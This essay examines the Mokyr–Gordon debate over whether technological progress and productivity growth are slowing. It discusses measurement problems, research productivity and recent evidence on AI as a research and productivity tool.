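An instrument can be necessary for a discovery without being enough to produce growth. Somebody also has to ask the right question and somebody has to turn the answer into a product, which people then have to adopt widely. Mokyr concedes part of this in the VoxEU column, where he says there is "no automatic mechanism that turns better science into improved technology". He expects engineers to turn science into technology better than before because they can now search the best available science almost instantly.

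Even when every step succeeds, the process can be very slow. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, almost 70 years after the invention of the barometer. In *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) cite an estimate that steam added little to British growth before 1830. By that estimate, nearly two centuries passed between the barometer and a large effect on the economy. Science and industry move faster now, but Gordon's forecast covers only 25 to 40 years. He could be right about incomes in 2040 even if Mokyr is right about what lasers will eventually make possible.

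Gordon spends more time arguing that people can partly foresee technology. He says Mokyr claims "without qualification" that history is a bad guide to the future and that economic historians should avoid predictions. This is unfair, because Mokyr qualifies the remark in his next sentence and then makes a prediction of his own.

Gordon argues that the inventions people foresee today, such as small robots and driverless cars, look minor beside the ones people foresaw in the past. In 1863 Jules Verne described a Paris of 1960 with trains on viaducts, cars with gas combustion engines and street lights connected by underground wires. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted heated and cooled air on tap, ready-cooked meals, photographs sent by telegraph and cars cheaper than horses. The 1939 World's Fair in New York displayed television and superhighways.

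Gordon chose these forecasts knowing which had come true. The *Journal* also expected strawberries the size of baseballs, and its readers could not have known which predictions to believe. He also admits that "the entire electronics and digital revolutions" came as a surprise. Someone who used his method at the World's Fair would have missed what he calls the third industrial revolution.

This objection does not undermine his main forecast, because the forecast only extends the average pace of recent decades. But he does not explain why that average should hold if research tools are improving as fast as Mokyr says. Mokyr does not say how much growth the tools should bring, or by when, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against him.

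### Can both fears be right?

In 2017 Mokyr made another argument against the pessimists, some of whom fear that machines will displace workers and others that innovation will be too weak to raise living standards much. He wrote that these predictions "cannot both be right", but that both could be wrong. In the 2015 paper, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth say only that the two fears point in opposite directions.

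Mass unemployment caused by machines would be hard to combine with stagnant productivity. If machines take over work that people used to do, the economy needs fewer hours of work to produce the same output, so output per hour rises. Suppose 100 workers each produce $30 worth of goods an hour, and machines replace ten of them while total output stays at $3,000 an hour. If those ten never work again, output per hour of work rises to $33.33, or by 11 percent.

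But displaced workers usually find other jobs, often worse ones. Suppose the ten now produce $10 an hour each, and the machines together use $70 of imported parts and fuel an hour. Total output is $3,030 for the same 100 hours of work, a gain of only 1 percent. Spread over a decade, that adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, far too little to reverse the slowdown Gordon describes. Yet a tenth of the workforce has lost good jobs. I made up these numbers, and real machines may do much better, but the example shows that the two fears are compatible.

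Something similar may have happened in Britain. Mokyr and colleagues describe how factories rapidly wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting after 1815. Yet Vickers and Ziebarth report that total factor productivity grew little during the classic Industrial Revolution, and that real wages did not rise until perhaps the mid-nineteenth century. Britain did not suffer mass technological unemployment, so the stronger form of the first fear was wrong. But both fears were partly right for a generation or so, because some workers lost their livelihoods to machines while the economy as a whole grew slowly, though both proved wrong in the long run.

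### What the authors have said since

Vickers and Ziebarth wrote their 2019 paper as background for a United Nations survey. They thanked Mokyr but said he was not responsible for its contents. They argue that breakthroughs take decades to affect the whole economy because they require other investments. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganized the shop floor, and cars needed roads. On this view, slow growth alongside impressive inventions is normal, and is not evidence that invention has weakened or that faster growth is coming. Vickers and Ziebarth say that only time will tell whether this period is different, and that none of the successful transitions of the past were "foreordained".

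In his Nobel lecture on December 8, 2025, Mokyr treated artificial intelligence mainly as another scientific instrument and called it "a fabulous RA" (research assistant). One of his slides makes the case with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote in under 20 seconds, which is weak evidence. He also mentioned the reading of medical images and a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. In 2017 he had thought AI might become the most effective research assistant but would never be the best researcher. He does not repeat that limit in the slides. He doesn't seem to regard AI as a major danger, since it is not among the three existential crises he named in an interview for Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025).

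He is more worried about institutions than he used to be. In 2017 he thought bad governments might do little harm to innovation worldwide, because scientists could move to countries that treated them better. In the lecture he says the market for scientific talent was free "until recently" and warns that immigration policies could drive researchers away. He also worries about populism, economic nationalism and misinformation. He still thinks competition between nations helps science, as the American response to Sputnik did, but he now calls it a "knife-edge problem" because it can also end in a disaster like August 1914.

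The published text of the lecture returns to the 2015 paper's first reason. As Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026) quotes it, Mokyr says growth is "not only sustainable but in fact inevitable" if people are to cope with climate change and aging populations. "Inevitable" must mean "necessary" here, because he adds that there is no guarantee institutions will respond in time. In the lecture he had said that human stupidity is the most serious headwind, whereas he takes Gordon to believe it is debt or aging. So Mokyr and Gordon both now think growth could falter for reasons other than a shortage of inventions, though they disagree about which ones.

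## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Mokyr and Gordon answered each other directly in 2018, when *Explorations in Economic History* published Mokyr's 2017 paper with a companion piece by Gordon. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, Gordon (2018) objects that he never claimed everything important had been invented. He is impressed by the "frenetic pace" of innovation and questions only how much it adds to productivity.

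The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth deny that technological progress will end within a few decades. Gordon says that growth has slowed, and on the official figures it has. Both claims can be true, because technology can keep advancing while growth slows. American output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75 percent from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97 percent from 2006 to 2016. Growth slowed even more sharply after 1970 in Western Europe and the richer economies of East Asia.

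The two sides can easily talk past each other. In one exchange, Mokyr wrote that breakthroughs could change life "in the foreseeable future" as much as they had since the American Civil War. Gordon took that to mean 50 years and used productivity to measure the change. Productivity had grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, so the same progress in 50 years would require 6 percent a year, which he found astounding. His arithmetic is right, but Mokyr had not given a number of years. They do disagree about the measure, because Mokyr doesn't accept productivity.

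### Do the statistics miss the progress?

Economists calculate TFP from GDP, and Mokyr thinks GDP suits a "wheat-and-steel economy" better than one in which services produce 70 to 80 percent of the value. Statisticians can count tons of steel, but they struggle to value a better diagnosis or a free map on a phone. They have always missed some of what new products are worth, but Mokyr claims they now miss more.

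Health care, which grew from 13.1 percent of American GDP in 1995 to 17.1 percent in 2014, shows how that could happen. Even if medicine was improving no faster than before, the same unrecorded improvement in a larger industry leaves a larger gap in the total. Mokyr also points to the growing variety of products. The average supermarket carried about 9,000 products in 1975 and almost 47,000 in 2008, and official price indexes leave out new products until people spend a lot on them.

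He also argues that the statistics overstate past productivity growth, because industry used up clean air and a stable climate without paying for them, and understate current growth, because people are now paying to limit the damage. Suppose a power company scraps a fossil-fuel plant that makes electricity for 15 cents a kilowatt-hour and builds a wind farm that makes it for 15.5 cents. At unchanged input prices, each kilowatt-hour now takes about 3 percent more inputs, so measured TFP falls by about 3 percent. But the old plant was also damaging the climate, and nobody subtracted that damage from its output. If the damage came to more than half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the switch makes society better off even though measured TFP falls.

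The example is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the slowdown to discount. Mokyr concedes that nobody knows how far the old figures overstate growth. The wind farm's customers also still pay slightly more for the same electricity, which matters if the question is what their incomes will buy.

Gordon's best reply is about timing. American productivity growth fell by 1.11 percentage points after 1970, rose by 0.88 points after 1996 and fell by 1.45 points after 2006. If measurement error explained this, measurement would have had to get worse, then better, then worse again, but statisticians' methods changed little and mostly improved. He also cites work showing that correcting one known error makes the slowdown about 0.3 points a year larger. Official prices for computers and communications equipment fall too slowly, which hides some output. American factories made less of this equipment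 after 2004, so the error hid less output than before.

If the productivity slowdown is an illusion, GDP must be leaving out new benefits that Americans receive every year, and the Chicago economist Chad Syverson estimated how much those benefits would have to be worth. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) notes that business productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2015. For the whole economy, he estimates that quarterly productivity growth fell by 0.324 percentage points. Over 43 quarters that compounds to 15 percent of GDP, or $2.7 trillion in 2015, which is $8,400 for every American. In the version published a year later, Syverson (2017) puts the total at $3 trillion or more.

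He checks this in four ways. Productivity also slowed in at least two dozen other advanced economies, and it slowed no more in countries that relied heavily on digital technology. The largest published estimate of what the internet is worth to consumers, which puts a generous value on the time they spend online, covers only about a third of the missing output. If the missing output came from the digital industries, their labor productivity would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years. And if firms were paying people to make things they then gave away, total income should exceed total recorded output. It did after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP, but the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from profits, not wages.

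Syverson considers none of these checks decisive alone, but together they make it hard to believe that free digital products explain the slowdown after 2004. They don't bear on the wind farm argument, because avoided climate damage is not something consumers get from the internet. He also measures the slowdown against a boom. Business productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year in 1974–94, so compared with those two decades there was hardly any slowdown after 2004. His test leaves out the earlier drop, in the 1970s, which matters more to Gordon's argument.

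Gordon accepts that GDP leaves out much of the value of smartphones, but he points out that it also left out much of the value of electric light, washing machines and the conquest of infectious disease, which he is sure were worth more. Mokyr answers that the inventions on Gordon's list took a century to arrive, while smartphones took less than a decade. Neither offers an estimate that treats both periods the same way, so this part of the dispute still rests on examples.

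### Gordon's forecast so far

In 2014 Gordon forecast that, after 2007, output per hour in the whole economy would grow by 1.3 percent a year and output per person by 0.9 percent. At that rate, output per person would have risen by about 18 percent from 2007 to 2025. At the old trend of 2.0 percent a year, it would have risen by about 43 percent. According to official figures for GDP and population, it rose by roughly a quarter, or about 1.2 percent a year.

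So Gordon was too pessimistic, but his forecast was much closer than the old trend. In the first decade, growth was even slower than he had forecast. By his own calculation, output per hour grew by only 0.97 percent a year between 2006 and 2016, and output per person aged 16 and over by 0.35 percent. Growth has been faster since. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, the BEA (2026), which compiles the national accounts, estimates that GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, though two quarters are weak evidence about a forecast that covers 25 to 40 years.

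He may have been wrong more about hours worked than about technology. Output per person grew by 1.2 percent a year. If output per hour grew at the 1.3 percent he predicted, hours per person fell by only about 0.1 percent a year, not the 0.4 percent he expected. The usual productivity figures cannot settle this, because they cover only nonfarm businesses. These make up about three-quarters of the economy, and their productivity has tended to grow faster than that of the economy as a whole.

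Gordon's gloomiest forecast, growth of 0.2 percent a year for the bottom 99 percent, now also looks too low. It subtracted half a percentage point a year for rising inequality. In 2018 he reported newer estimates that count all national income, taxes and government benefits. They showed that after-tax income growth for the bottom 90 percent had trailed average growth by only 0.25 points a year since 2000. The gap for the bottom 99 percent would normally be smaller still.

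Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has a separate $400 bet with Gordon that business productivity will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson was ahead in March 2025, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He was not yet claiming victory in early 2026, according to a newsletter post by one of his co-authors, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

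The figures since then favor Brynjolfsson, though he could still lose in the remaining three years. In an August 2026 essay, Syverson puts productivity growth at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter alone, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

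Winning would not prove that AI was responsible. Syverson points out that productivity sped up while spending on AI was still small. He also found that sectors using more AI had improved more, but the relationship was so weak that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, but he admits that dropping retail from the comparison would be "thin statistical ice". In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that the rise more likely came from firms letting go of workers they had kept on through the pandemic, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

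Brynjolfsson sees the same revival as a sign that AI is starting to bring benefits. He said in the Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune (2026), that AI was moving from experiment to "structural utility". His evidence includes a small group of firms whose AI agents take hours to finish work that used to take weeks. Many more firms may follow, but such a small group cannot yet account for much of a national average.

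Gordon had not changed his mind when Marketplace spoke to him in 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said, though he added that he would be happy to be wrong. He expected AI to raise productivity, but not as much as electricity or computers had, and he doubted that it could automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens his argument about automation. His comparison with smartphones is more convincing, since they were also impressive and productivity still grew slowly.

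Productivity can also be mismeasured when firms adopt a new technology. To use it well, they retrain people and redesign their work, but the accounts usually record this investment as an expense and not as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once the investments pay off, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock named the J-curve. Syverson says the low phase can last well over a decade. He may be right, but then ten years of poor productivity figures would not prove optimists about AI wrong.

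### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Mokyr expects better instruments to keep discovery going. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) tested something close to this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

To count researchers consistently, they divide research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then compare that count with results such as the density of computer chips, crop yields, years of life saved by medical research and the growth of individual firms.

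In their best-known case, computer chips, density kept up with Moore's Law, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. (Gordon, citing an earlier draft, gives a factor of 15.) Measuring results by TFP growth, they find that research effort across the American economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year.

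These researchers had the computers, lasers and gene sequencers that Mokyr celebrates. The tools must have helped, but not enough to stop the decline, and this is the most serious evidence against him. Growth continued because societies kept adding researchers.

The measured fall in research productivity depends on counting progress in percentages. Going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, researchers would appear to have become vastly more productive. Percentages are the better choice for a debate about growth rates, but a fall in this measure does not mean that scientists are discovering less.

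The United States issued 27.9 percent more patents in 2016 than in 2006, a faster rise than in the decade before. Mokyr offers the growth in patents as a sign that invention is healthy, while Gordon finds it paradoxical that more inventive activity has yielded less. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its growth had stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents had declined. If they are right, some of the problem lies outside research, perhaps in competition or in how firms spread and use ideas. But a firm can file more patents without having better ideas, so their result qualifies the work of Bloom and his colleagues without overturning it.

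### AI as a research tool

If each advance takes more researchers than the last, a machine that does research could matter more than one that answers customers' questions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes further inventions easier. They take this as a sign of faster productivity growth to come.

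*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, reusing those hours equally well would give each scientist about a fifth more research time. At the rate of decline that Bloom and his colleagues found, that would make up for roughly four years of falling research productivity, but it would not reverse the trend if it happened only once.

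The survey also suggests why the gain might be smaller. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI seems to be helping many of them think of experiments faster than they can run them. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. A survey of scientists' time cannot show how many of those hypotheses are good or whether they will lead to anything useful to the economy.

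Progress in mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

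This is strong evidence for Mokyr's view that new tools can make old problems solvable, and it goes beyond the role of research assistant that he had in mind. It isn't evidence about growth, because a theorem about waves counts as a success without anyone having to build a factory, run a clinical trial or persuade a customer. The theorem may still have uses one day.

Those slower steps are central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The slow payoff from electricity in factories supports their view.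 But they argue about what limits the pace without measuring it, and AI might spread faster than electric motors did because it needs less new equipment in each workplace.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a similar view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They say that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They mean this as a caution to people in the AI industry, some of whom expect the economy to double every year. Even after allowing for population growth, 4 to 5 percent would be at least three times the rate that Gordon forecast for output per person.
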